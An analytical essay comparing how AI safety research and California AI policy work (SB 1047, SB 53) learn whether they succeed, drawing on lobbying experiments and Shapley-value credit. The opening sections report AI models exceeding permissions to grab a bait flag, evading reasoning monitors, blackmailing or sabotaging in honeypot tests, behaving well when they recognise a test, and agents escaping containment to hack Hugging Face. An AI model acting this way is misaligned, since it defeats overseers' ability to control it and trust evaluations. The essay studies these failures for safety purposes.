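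Newer models raise the same difficulty. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, includes a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the set-up. The model has to solve a security puzzle and prove it by retrieving a hidden string called a flag, and OpenAI put a second flag in the surrounding test software as bait. The post objects that the situation is contrived and that in at least half of the runs GPT-6 Astra reasoned about how it would be graded.

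That alone doesn't show the model would otherwise have taken the bait. An experiment like Anthropic's would be needed to show how much of the fall from 48% to zero came from the model recognising the test. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes through its highlights in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to those highlights, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he thinks similar scores mean developers are losing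 ground.

A little arithmetic shows how he could be right. If a is the share of tests that the model recognises,

measured rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose two models never misbehave when they recognise a test, and each misbehaves in 2% of tests overall. If the earlier model recognises half the tests, it misbehaves in 4% of the others. If the later model recognises 80%, it misbehaves in 10% of the others. This calculation assumes that models behave better when they recognise a test, but there was no sign of that in Anthropic's financial-crime scenarios. A model could also show more signs of awareness because it writes about being tested more often, without noticing tests more often. Mowshowitz's conclusion is plausible, but similar scores alone can't establish either that conclusion or that safety has stayed the same.

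### Training on the test

Claude Sonnet 4.5's results were good partly because Anthropic had trained the model on scenarios much like the company's own honeypots. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models trained this way, and its experiments show why Anthropic stopped.

The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, which they tested on three honeypots, scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model's initial training on general text had finished before Anthropic published the best-known scenarios of this kind, so it could not have read about them. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average. The researchers then generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Training the model on about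 10,000 examples in which the AI resisted the temptation reduced misbehaviour only to 15%.

Next they improved the examples by giving a model extra instructions while it wrote the responses, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules. They removed these instructions before training. The new responses more often discussed why the unethical option was wrong. Training on the best set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much data of this kind reduced it to about 1%.

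In a quite different dataset, "difficult advice", a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice, with no goal of its own at stake.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount (million tokens) | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, AI resists | 30 | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, AI resists and discusses its reasons | about 30 | about 3% |
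| More of the same | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users on ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

The last two training sets did equally well on the honeypots, though one needed far less data. They differed on an automated audit, which covers a much broader range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios similar to the honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Kutasov and colleagues call training on near-copies of a test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmails anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaves far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic used the newer methods.

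A researcher who watched only the honeypot score would have seen it improve from 22% to 15%, then to 3% and 1%, and would have had good reason to generate more scenarios. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and the feedback was quick and clear throughout.

Training on near-copies of tests may also have made Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at spotting honeypots. Anthropic's system card gives some indirect support for this, because the model's internal feature for fake or suspicious content became much more active on honeypots during training. If so, the model recognizes tests partly because it was trained on similar ones, and the case should not count twice as evidence that tests fail.

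The audit that exposed the difference is also a test with a finite set of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0% on the honeypots without training on near-copies of them, so its score is better evidence of safety than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0%. Kutasov and colleagues still say they can't rule out situations in which the model would choose to take catastrophic action.

### Five studies that share an assumption

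Before releasing a model, someone has to decide what all the tests together imply about it. Bowkis and colleagues call the result an overall safety assessment, by which they mean an estimate of the probability that the new model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal).

They see two weak points in any such estimate. One is that researchers have to judge how much they can infer about the model they care about from a proxy, such as an honesty test or an experiment on a weaker model. They have no known answers to check that judgement against, and people can share a mistake of this kind for a long time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

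The other weak point is in combining the evidence. Even if every study is sound, they may all depend on an assumption that could turn out to be false. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of what drives a model's behaviour, and so would all fail if that theory were wrong.

Numbers make the size of the problem easier to see. Suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a hidden goal. It runs five studies to look for one, and none of them finds anything. Such a study never raises a false alarm, but it misses a real hidden goal 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five studies miss a real goal is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Bayes' rule then gives

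chance of a hidden goal = (0.2 × 0.0024) / (0.2 × 0.0024 + 0.8) ≈ 0.06%

or roughly 1 in 1,600. Most people would find that reassuring.

Now suppose that all five studies work only if the model can't tell that it is in a study. There is a 10% chance that a model with a hidden goal can tell, in which case it behaves well in all five. Otherwise each study misses the goal with probability 2/9, independently of the others. Taken alone, each study is exactly as good as before, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 2/9 is still 30%. But now

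chance that all five miss = 0.1 + 0.9 × (2/9)⁵ ≈ 10%

and the chance of a hidden goal comes out at about 2.5%, or 1 in 40. That is some forty times the team's first estimate, though no individual study contains a mistake.

More studies of the same kind would hardly reduce the risk. Even a thousand would leave it above 2.4%. One more study with the same 30% miss rate that worked even if the model had information about it would cut the risk to about 0.75%. So the team should spend its money on a different kind of evidence, even if the new method is slower or less tidy than its current one.

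To estimate the final risk, the team has to know which assumption its studies share and how likely that assumption is to fail. If the chance of failure were 1% instead of 10%, the final risk would be about 0.3%. Researchers can easily see that two papers use the same technique, but other links, such as a bias shared by all the reviewers, are harder to notice. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had excluded that possibility would lose its value at once. A team could avoid some of these problems by basing its case on a few key studies, but then it would have to trust whoever chose them.

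Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make these problems worse. Copies of one AI model share the same training, so they are likely to share blind spots, and they can produce far more studies than people can review. Many agreeing results would then look like much stronger evidence than they were. Safety engineering offers a partial remedy. Analysts in that field have proposed using diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to map which pieces of evidence depend on one another, which can help when people have already thought of the dependencies.

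Their argument shows how a careful team could end up badly overconfident. It doesn't show how often that happens, and they offer no estimate.

### How far experiments can correct the measures

Defenders of technical research can rightly reply that technical work uncovered each of these failures, and that a field is much better off when it can discover that its measures are misleading. Ren and colleagues found the overlap between safety and capability scores by calculating it. Anthropic's researchers measured the effect of evaluation awareness by intervening inside the model. Kutasov and colleagues discovered the limits of training on near-copies by running a broader audit.

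Experiments also help rule out bad ideas, even when they can't certify good ones. In one experiment, training on 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation did rather little, though it sounds like an obvious fix. But the same study shows that a quick negative result can lead researchers to reject a useful approach. The same scenarios with better responses brought the misbehaviour score down to 3%. Training on the advice data reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, but the figure was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the last preparation step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's principles more closely. A team that had tried only the rougher version would probably have abandoned the most efficient method in the study.

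Failing a test isn't always clear evidence either. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude Sonnet 4 treated some honeypots as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. In one scenario, it misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Such a failure still points to a gap in the training, which the researchers traced largely to safety data that was almost entirely ordinary chat. It is harder to say how often the failure would lead to harm in real use.

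The reply also depends on having a second measure that can contradict the first. The researchers had one in each of these cases, either a set of capability scores, a way to weaken the model's recognition of tests, or a broader audit. If all the available measures share the same flaw, their agreement will look like confirmation. Nobody knows how many such failures remain, because the known ones are only those that another measure exposed.

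It also takes much longer to learn whether a score is informative than to get one. Anthropic released two models whose training included near-copies before it changed its methods, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders before deciding that it had learned little from its scores. A researcher may get a result every hour or two and still wait months to learn whether those results meant anything. The long delays in policy work should be compared with those months, not with the hour or two it takes to get a result.

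For today's models, it may be acceptable to take some months to discover that a test was invalid. Kutasov and colleagues say that models are not yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to be catastrophic. Bowkis and colleagues say that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to write out their intentions or do something plainly deceptive. Both studies came out before GPT-6.2 Astra, which was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests, so misbehaviour may already be getting harder to catch. If a model could do irreversible harm, people might discover that a test was invalid only after the harm was done.

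Researchers may still be able to get some of the missing feedback. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts questions that are hard for them but that an expert can mark, then checking which review methods lead them to the right answers. They also suggest having AI agents work through research projects that people have already finished and whose outcomes are known. Researchers could then measure how often reviewers are wrong, at least on questions that someone can already answer.

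## How policy work learns whether it is succeeding

Advocates can't repeat a legislative vote to check whether the result was luck, whereas a safety researcher who distrusts a test can build another one and run it the next week. Advocates have to learn from whatever evidence a proposal produces on its way from an idea to a change in the world, a process that wasn't designed to give them feedback.

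California has taken AI safety proposals through most of the policy process. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill on the most advanced AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published their report in June 2025. That September he signed SB 53, a narrower bill also by Wiener, which took effect in January 2026. The table follows SB 53 from the experts' report to the law's effects, some of which nobody can see yet.

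| Stage | What people can see, and who sees it | When, for SB 53 | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | The writers get comments and requests for advice | Draft in March 2025, final report in June | The news, the writers' reputations |
| Draft text and meetings | Advocates get replies and edits from legislative staff | No public record, but usually within days | Politeness, staff turnover |
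| Sponsor | Everyone sees a legislator introduce the bill | 7 January 2025 | The legislator's other priorities |
| Amendments | Everyone sees the wording, but only negotiators know the reasons | Seven times, February to September 2025 | Bargaining by other groups |
| Votes | Everyone sees the count | Eleven times, March to September 2025 | Party loyalty, changes to the text |
| Signature or veto | Everyone sees the decision, often with reasons | 29 September 2025 | The state budget, the governor's ambitions |
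| Rule-making | Agencies see problems first, the public sees finished guidance | Major choices still open in November 2026 | Staffing, a change of administration |
| Enforcement | The Attorney General sees possible violations, the public sees penalties | Possible since January 2026 | Official discretion, few cases |
| Company conduct | The public sees published plans, the state gets some confidential reports | First state summary due from January 2027 | Voluntary practice, other laws |
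| Lower risk | Nobody sees it directly | No date | Almost everything |

The earliest signals are quick, private and noncommittal. An aide who calls a draft interesting may say the same to its opponents. Once a legislator introduces a bill, much of the evidence becomes public. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a dated history of the bill, lists seven sets of amendments and eleven recorded votes in under nine months. Someone working on SB 53 had a new public result about every two weeks. That is much slower than an experiment that takes an hour or two, but much faster than the wait of years that people complain about.

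### Two bills with nearly the same Senate vote

Under SB 1047, developers whose models cost over $100 million to train would have had to test them for the ability to cause critical harm. They would also have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down completely (Tech Policy Press, 2024). Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. It passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

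A year later the Senate gave SB 53 its final approval by 29 votes to 8. Nobody could have predicted from these two counts which bill the governor would sign. The usual odds didn't point to a veto of SB 1047 either. CalMatters (2024) reports that Newsom vetoed nearly 16% of the 1,200 or so bills that reached him in 2024, so a typical bill had about a five in six chance of becoming law. In 2021 he had vetoed less than 8%. The odds vary partly because he often vetoes bills over their cost to the state budget. SB 1047 also attracted unusual outside pressure. Eight of California's members of Congress intervened over it, although it was a state bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

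Vote counts are also hard to compare over time, because the text changes between votes. In May 2025 the Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, before Wiener added the requirement that the largest AI companies publish their safety practices. He announced that requirement on 9 July in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, and by September eight senators opposed the bill. An advocate who used the May vote to measure support for the requirement would have been misled.

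Amendments are more informative, at least about what a bill has lost. *SB 53* (2025), prepared by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for the hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the ways in which legislators narrowed the bill to meet objections. They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold for the full set of developer duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also required developers to report certain kinds of incident only if these caused actual harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

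Anyone who had backed the bill could read that list and see within days what they had given up in the compromise. It was harder to tell what they had gained, since nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed the bill with the audits still in it. The list of supporters and opponents was also slightly out of date. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments, which had appeared late the previous week. The full Assembly voted the next day.

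### What advocates could learn from the veto

A veto usually comes with an explanation, unlike most failed experiments. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and said any solution had to draw on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe and that developers must adopt safety protocols.

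Taken literally, Newsom's explanation for vetoing SB 1047 was a request for a law that covered more models and regulated them by use. Supporters of the bill found it hard to believe that he wanted one. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said Newsom had accused the bill of going both too far and not far enough, and that he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to make changes. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thought the real reason was worry about the industry, successful lobbying, Newsom's presidential ambitions or some mixture. He found only one commentator who took even part of the explanation at face value. Even so, he expected California to turn next to rules about particular uses of AI.

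SB 53 partly tests these readings. Most of its duties apply to developers that have over $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, regardless of how the model is used. Both of Newsom's main objections to SB 1047 therefore also applied to SB 53, but he signed it. Mowshowitz seems to have been right that wider coverage would not have saved SB 1047, but his forecast of use-based rules was wrong for SB 53.

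A different part of Newsom's message, his commitment to further work on AI safeguards, proved reliable. On the day of the veto, his office announced in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) that experts including computer scientist Fei-Fei Li would help the state develop workable safeguards, and that Newsom would keep working with the legislature in its next session. Wiener replied that he looked forward to engaging with the group. He introduced SB 53 exactly 100 days after the veto and expanded it three weeks after the experts published their final report.

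*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It recommended more disclosure by developers, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents, and SB 53 contains a version of each. It also favoured third-party assessment, which the legislature didn't make compulsory. The practical lesson of the veto was to wait for the governor's experts and build on what they said. Advocates could have drawn that lesson on the day of the veto, and Wiener evidently did.

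That lesson was less obvious in September 2024, when nobody could be sure whether the promise of further study was sincere or a polite way to bury the issue. The signing of SB 53 a year later doesn't show what had been wrong with SB 1047, because several things had changed at once and we can't tell which of them mattered. SB 53 was much narrower, and it came after a report that the governor had commissioned. The evidence of danger had also grown. Bommasani and colleagues describe rapid gains in AI capability since the veto, and they say that evidence on weapons risks and loss of control had strengthened even in the three months since their own draft.

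By late 2026 the veto looked different again. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom, facing alarm over rogue AI incidents, had revived parts of the bill he vetoed. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which his office published in November, recommends mandatory standards, ongoing independent oversight and a power for the state to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. Anyone who had concluded in 2025 that advocates should ask for less would now have to consider how much a few alarming incidents can change. But these are only recommendations, and Newsom's last term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide on any resulting bills.

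### After the signature

The long delays begin once a bill becomes law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. Anyone can check whether a company has published one, but publication is weak evidence that the company has changed, because many developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily, as Bommasani and colleagues noted before the law existed. SB 53 also requires developers to follow their frameworks and bans misleading statements about them, but outsiders can't easily tell whether these rules make a company more careful.

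Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The public has no right to see those reports. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature an anonymized annual summary. Even a count of incidents will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if AI systems cause more harm or if companies get better at noticing and reporting it.

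Officials still have basic choices to make about how SB 53 will work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) mentions the questions of which companies such policies should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It describes SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Singer was a lead writer of the report SB 53 drew on, so he is not a neutral judge of the approach, but the description fits the law's text. If the law works as intended, policy workers will get some feedback they have never had.

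One useful but discouraging result has already come in. AI agents from OpenAI broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the incident fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to a September 2026 article by Pho. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Only a year earlier, legislators had limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Wiener now says Newsom should have gone with the original draft.

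He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the case doesn't show that a broader law would have prevented the attack, only that the definition leaves out events serious enough to alarm the governor. This information came about a year after the amendment and eight months after the law took effect. That is closer to the time researchers have needed to discover that a test was misleading than to the decades people sometimes imagine policy feedback takes.

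Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that a law has reduced the risk of one. SB 53 addresses catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose the chance of one is 1% a year without the law and 0.5% with it. A year with no catastrophe is 99% likely if the law does nothing and 99.5% likely if it halves the risk, which is only about 1.005 times as likely. A hundred years without a catastrophe would still be only about 1.7 times as likely if the law halves the risk. The same calculation applies to a technical team that says it has halved the risk.

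A law may also not last long enough for anyone to learn whether it works. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, stress that politics continues after a bill passes. They cite the American Tax Reform Act of 1986, a bipartisan success that gradually unravelled. But airline deregulation survived strong early opposition because it created forces that kept it in place. When Newsom signed SB 53, Lima-Strong (2025) pointed out in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law* that Congress might override state rules of this kind. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. Those would survive a repeal in California, but a federal law could displace all three.

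### How often campaigns fail anyway

An advocate whose bill has failed needs to know how often bills fail regardless of what advocates do. Histories of lobbying are a poor guide, since people mostly write about dramatic fights. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) avoided this bias in *Lobbying and Policy Change* by choosing issues at random. They sampled organisations from the reports that lobbyists must file with the US government, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to social workers' fees in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 people, beginning in 1999, and followed each issue for about four years.

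Policy had not changed at all on almost 70% of the issues after two years, or on about 60% after four. Where it had changed after four years, significant changes outnumbered modest ones by more than two to one. Advocates lobbied on 62 of the issues for at least six years.

This pattern makes both failure and partial progress hard to interpret. A campaign that achieves nothing in two years may still be a good one if most campaigns achieve nothing in that time. And if change tends to come all at once, a lack of small gains doesn't mean that a large one is far off. A Cato Institute review of the book gives the example of sulphur in petrol, where the permitted level had changed little for many years before the Environmental Protection Agency cut it by 90%.

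Whether policy work looks successful can depend on when it is evaluated. In 1997 the Interior Department restricted the land that mining companies could use for processing ore, which pleased environmental groups. The industry fought the restriction in Congress, but by the end of 1999 it had won an exemption for only one large mine. An evaluator at that point would have recorded a clear win for the environmentalists. After the 2000 election, the new president's appointees cancelled the restriction.

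Money was a surprisingly weak predictor of success. In their synopsis, Baumgartner and colleagues say that resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. This doesn't mean that money is useless, since the two sides of an issue usually had similar resources, partly because a strong push for change tends to provoke a strong defence. Policy changed on five of the 12 issues where the side that wanted change had far more resources, but on only one of the seven where the defenders of existing policy did.

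The president's position mattered much more. In the researchers' statistical model, existing policy had an 88% chance of surviving for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance when it was. This fits what happened in California, where two bills had similar support in the Senate but the governor signed one and vetoed the other. But the study covers federal issues from around 2000, most of them with some connection to Congress, so its 60% failure rate doesn't apply directly to AI bills in a state whose legislature passes over a thousand bills a year.

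Teles and Schmitt illustrate the problem by comparing two campaigns. Supporters of American health care reform had worked for decades and suffered a major defeat in the early 1990s. They spent hundreds of millions of dollars, worked out the policy in advance, and brought potential opponents such as small businesses into talks. Congress passed their reform in 2010. Supporters of cap and trade, a system of tradable limits on carbon emissions, did many of the same things for more than a decade. They united environmental groups behind one plan, won the support of large companies, and had the help of former vice president Al Gore and his Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the Senate floor.

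Teles and Schmitt think the difference between the two campaigns' results may have been mainly "dumb luck", though they allow that it may also reflect how well each campaign carried out its strategy. Two campaigns are too few to show which explanation is right. If luck did play a large part, advocates who studied the first campaign for lessons and the second for mistakes would be drawing conclusions from results that owed much to chance.

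### How many bills a fair test would need

Even an effect that doubles a bill's chance of passing, from 10% to 20%, takes about 200 bills in each of two groups to detect, and smaller improvements take many more. Suppose a new style of advocacy raises the chance from the old style's 10% to 15%. That would still be valuable, with half as many successes again for the same number of bills. The number needed in each group is roughly

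n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two chances of passing, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With 0.10 and 0.15, the formula gives 683, and a slightly more exact version gives 686. The analyst therefore needs about 690 bills in each group, or nearly 1,400 altogether. If 20 comparable AI bills came up each year and half of them got the new style, the study would take 69 years.

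A researcher can run 690 test prompts on each of two models in an afternoon.

The calculation rests on assumptions that favor the advocate. It assumes that the analyst assigns the two styles at random, that the underlying chances stay the same throughout, and that passing means the same thing for every bill. SB 53's many amendments make the last assumption doubtful. The formula also assumes that the bills' outcomes are independent, although bills in one session face the same governor and budget. If each session has 20 bills that all get the same style of advocacy, and their outcomes have a correlation of only 0.05, the number of bills needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, to about 1,350 in each group.

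Test prompts are often not independent either. Researchers may generate hundreds of them from a few templates, in which case 690 prompts contain much less information than 690 independent prompts would. But unlike an advocate, who can't create more legislative sessions, a researcher can write more templates and can give both models the same prompts so that a hard prompt affects both.

About 20 bills in each group are enough to detect a large effect, such as one that raises a bill's chance of success from 10% to 50%. Experienced advocates could therefore learn that a governor's opposition usually defeats a bill, but not whether one kind of briefing works slightly better than another. Baumgartner and colleagues faced the same limit. Their 98 issues were enough to show the effect of the president's position. Weaker correlations, such as the one between a side's size and its success, were not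 statistically significant, but the sample may have been too small to detect modest effects.

Advocates can get more data by counting smaller events, such as committee votes or accepted amendments, but Teles and Schmitt warn that these can mislead. A minor law may let politicians feel they have dealt with a problem, and it can exhaust the people who campaigned for it. An early win can also alert opponents. So far, California's governor has not treated the problem as dealt with after signing SB 53, since he proposed stronger measures 14 months later. But he did so after a series of frightening incidents, and nobody can say what he would have done without them.

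### What the public record settles

Policy workers have one advantage over alignment researchers: votes, legal texts and vetoes are public and dated, and people rarely disagree about what they were. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, every group that had worked on the bill knew the same day that it had not become law, though his motives are open to argument. By contrast, Anthropic's researchers needed further experiments to work out what Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect honeypot score meant.

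Some official results are less clear. In the final Assembly vote on SB 53, 14 of the 80 members were recorded as voting neither for nor against, and an advocate can't tell from the count whether they had a scheduling problem or quietly opposed the bill. Still, an advocate can compare an early draft with the final law and see every clause that changed, whereas researchers have no comparable way to read a model's goals.

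Comparing texts shows exactly what the government decided, but it is much less helpful for predicting what the decision will do. Anyone can verify that the maximum fine in SB 53 fell from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that faces the full set of duties, that is a drop from 2% of revenue to 0.2%. For the largest developers, either fine would be a tiny expense. The cut may have greatly weakened the law, or it may have made almost no difference because companies care more about their reputations than about fines of this size. Advocates will learn more about its effect only when a company has a reason to break the law.

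## Who gets credit for a result

Even if the advocates behind SB 53 knew exactly what it had achieved, each of them would still have to work out how much of the achievement was theirs. The usual method is to ask what would have happened without them. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes this as a subtraction:

counterfactual impact = value of the world with the actor − value of the world without the actor

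The formula works well for someone acting alone but gives odd answers when several groups push for the same thing, as they usually do in politics.

### When the credits don't add up

Suppose a bill needs the support of group A and at least one of groups B and C to pass. All three support it, it passes, and we count its passage as worth 1. Without A the bill would have failed, so A's counterfactual impact is 1. Without B it would still have passed, because C supported it, so B's impact is 0, and so is C's by the same reasoning. Yet B and C can't both have been useless, since the bill would have failed if neither had supported it.

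The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides the credit differently. For each order in which the groups could join the campaign one at a time, all the credit goes to the group whose arrival first makes the bill certain to pass. Each group's share is its average credit across all the possible orders.

| Order of joining | Group that tips the bill |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
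| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A tips the bill in four of the six orders and gets 2/3 of the credit. B and C get 1/6 each.

If the bill instead needs all three groups, it fails when any one is missing, so each group has a counterfactual impact of 1. Each can truthfully tell its funders that the law would not exist without it, and anyone who adds up the three reports will count three laws instead of one. Shapley values always add up to the total, which here is one law, so each group gets 1/3.

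Double counting can waste money. Suppose the law is worth $900,000 to the public, and each of the three groups would have to spend $400,000. Each group reasons that, if the other two take part, its $400,000 buys $900,000 of benefit. All three go ahead and together spend $1.2 million on a law worth $900,000. Each group's Shapley share of the benefit is only $300,000, so groups that used it would not have gone ahead. The opposite mistake is possible in the first example, where B and C may each notice that their impact is zero and leave the work to the other, and then the bill fails.

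Sempere, who describes his own enthusiasm as "on the verge of partisanship", prefers the Shapley value in cases like these. *Cooperative or competitive altruism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and calls it "indisputably correct" for situations where people cooperate. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.)

That is too strong, because the Shapley value can be a bad guide to what to do next. If A and C have firmly committed, a funder who pays B to join them achieves nothing, even though B's Shapley value is 1/6. Similarly, if two of the three groups in the $900,000 example have already spent their money, the third should go ahead. Ordinary counterfactual reasoning gets both cases right, and it can handle uncertainty as well. If A is certain to support the bill and C has a 70% chance of doing so, B's expected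 impact is 30%. Much of the trouble in the examples arises because groups treat one another's decisions as fixed when they aren't.

Counterfactual impact is therefore the better guide for someone deciding whether to join or fund a campaign, as long as they consider how everyone else will respond. The Shapley value is more useful afterwards, for example to a funder comparing the track records of three groups that worked together. But it depends on who counts as a contributor. The bill in the first example also needs the governor's signature. If we count the governor as a contributor, A's share falls from 2/3 to 5/12 and the shares of B and C each fall from 1/6 to 1/12, even though the campaign is the same.

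Passing a law also tends to be all or nothing. A campaign with nine-tenths of the support it needs may achieve nothing, and the last tenth then seems to achieve everything. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, criticise the movement's charity assessments for relying on a kind of marginal reasoning whose assumptions fail in many contexts. Passing a bill, which needs a majority and a signature, seems to be one of those contexts.

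Both measures also require someone to know which combinations of supporters would have been enough. In the examples we simply made that up.

### What field experiments on lobbying found

The most direct way to test whether lobbying makes a difference is to withhold it at random. As the sample-size calculation for advocacy showed, doing this with whole bills could take decades. Researchers can avoid this by randomising which legislators are lobbied on which bills. Sixteen bills and 81 legislators make 1,296 pairs in one session.

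*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments of this kind, run between 2016 and 2018 with three lobbyists in two American state legislatures. In the first, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues and had once interned in a southern state's legislature briefed lawmakers there face to face on randomly selected veterans' bills. The researchers then checked whether those lawmakers were more likely to cosponsor the bills, which means adding their names in public support.

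The other three experiments concerned higher education funding in a northern state. A private college's lobbyist ran two of them and the president of a trade association ran the third. They emailed lawmakers information about a programme and asked them to support it on Twitter.

| Experiment | Support without the lobbyist's information | Support with it | Estimated effect in percentage points (standard error) |
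|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Veterans' bills, in person | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| 2. College funding, by email | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| 3. The same, a year later | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
| 4. Student aid, by email | 0% | 0% | 0.0 |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. In the second and third experiments, the comparison group also got an email asking for a tweet, but without the page of research, so these experiments tested the effect of the research more than the effect of being contacted. In the fourth, the comparison group heard nothing from the association's president, and nobody in either group tweeted.

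The counts behind these percentages are tiny. In the second experiment, lawmakers endorsed the college's programmes three times with the research and six times without it. The result still rules out an effect as large as the 12 points Grose and others found in an earlier experiment, in which lobbyists succeeded only if they took legislators' staff to dinner. In the veterans' experiment, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 3, so a modest benefit is possible.

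In that experiment, a third group of lawmakers got the same information from a member of the legislature's own staff. Camp and colleagues have only weak evidence for describing this staffer as influential. Lawmakers supported 26.7% of the bills the staffer was assigned to brief them on, about 10 points more than the comparison group. But by chance, the staffer's assignments included an unusually large share of two popular bills. Adjusting for this reduced the effect to 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

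An experiment in the same legislature a year earlier gives better evidence about staff briefings. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, had a staffer brief 76 lawmakers, each on four veterans' bills drawn at random from 16. The staffer worked for the legislature's veterans' caucus, which had not endorsed any of the bills. Lawmakers cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others. After adjusting for the bill and the lawmaker, the effect was 5.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.4 points either way.

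One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting mistake. Lawmakers who were briefed on that bill were 17 points less likely to vote for it, so they seem to have used the information and not just voted to please the staffer. But this was one bill, and only about a quarter of the lawmakers were due to be briefed on any given bill.

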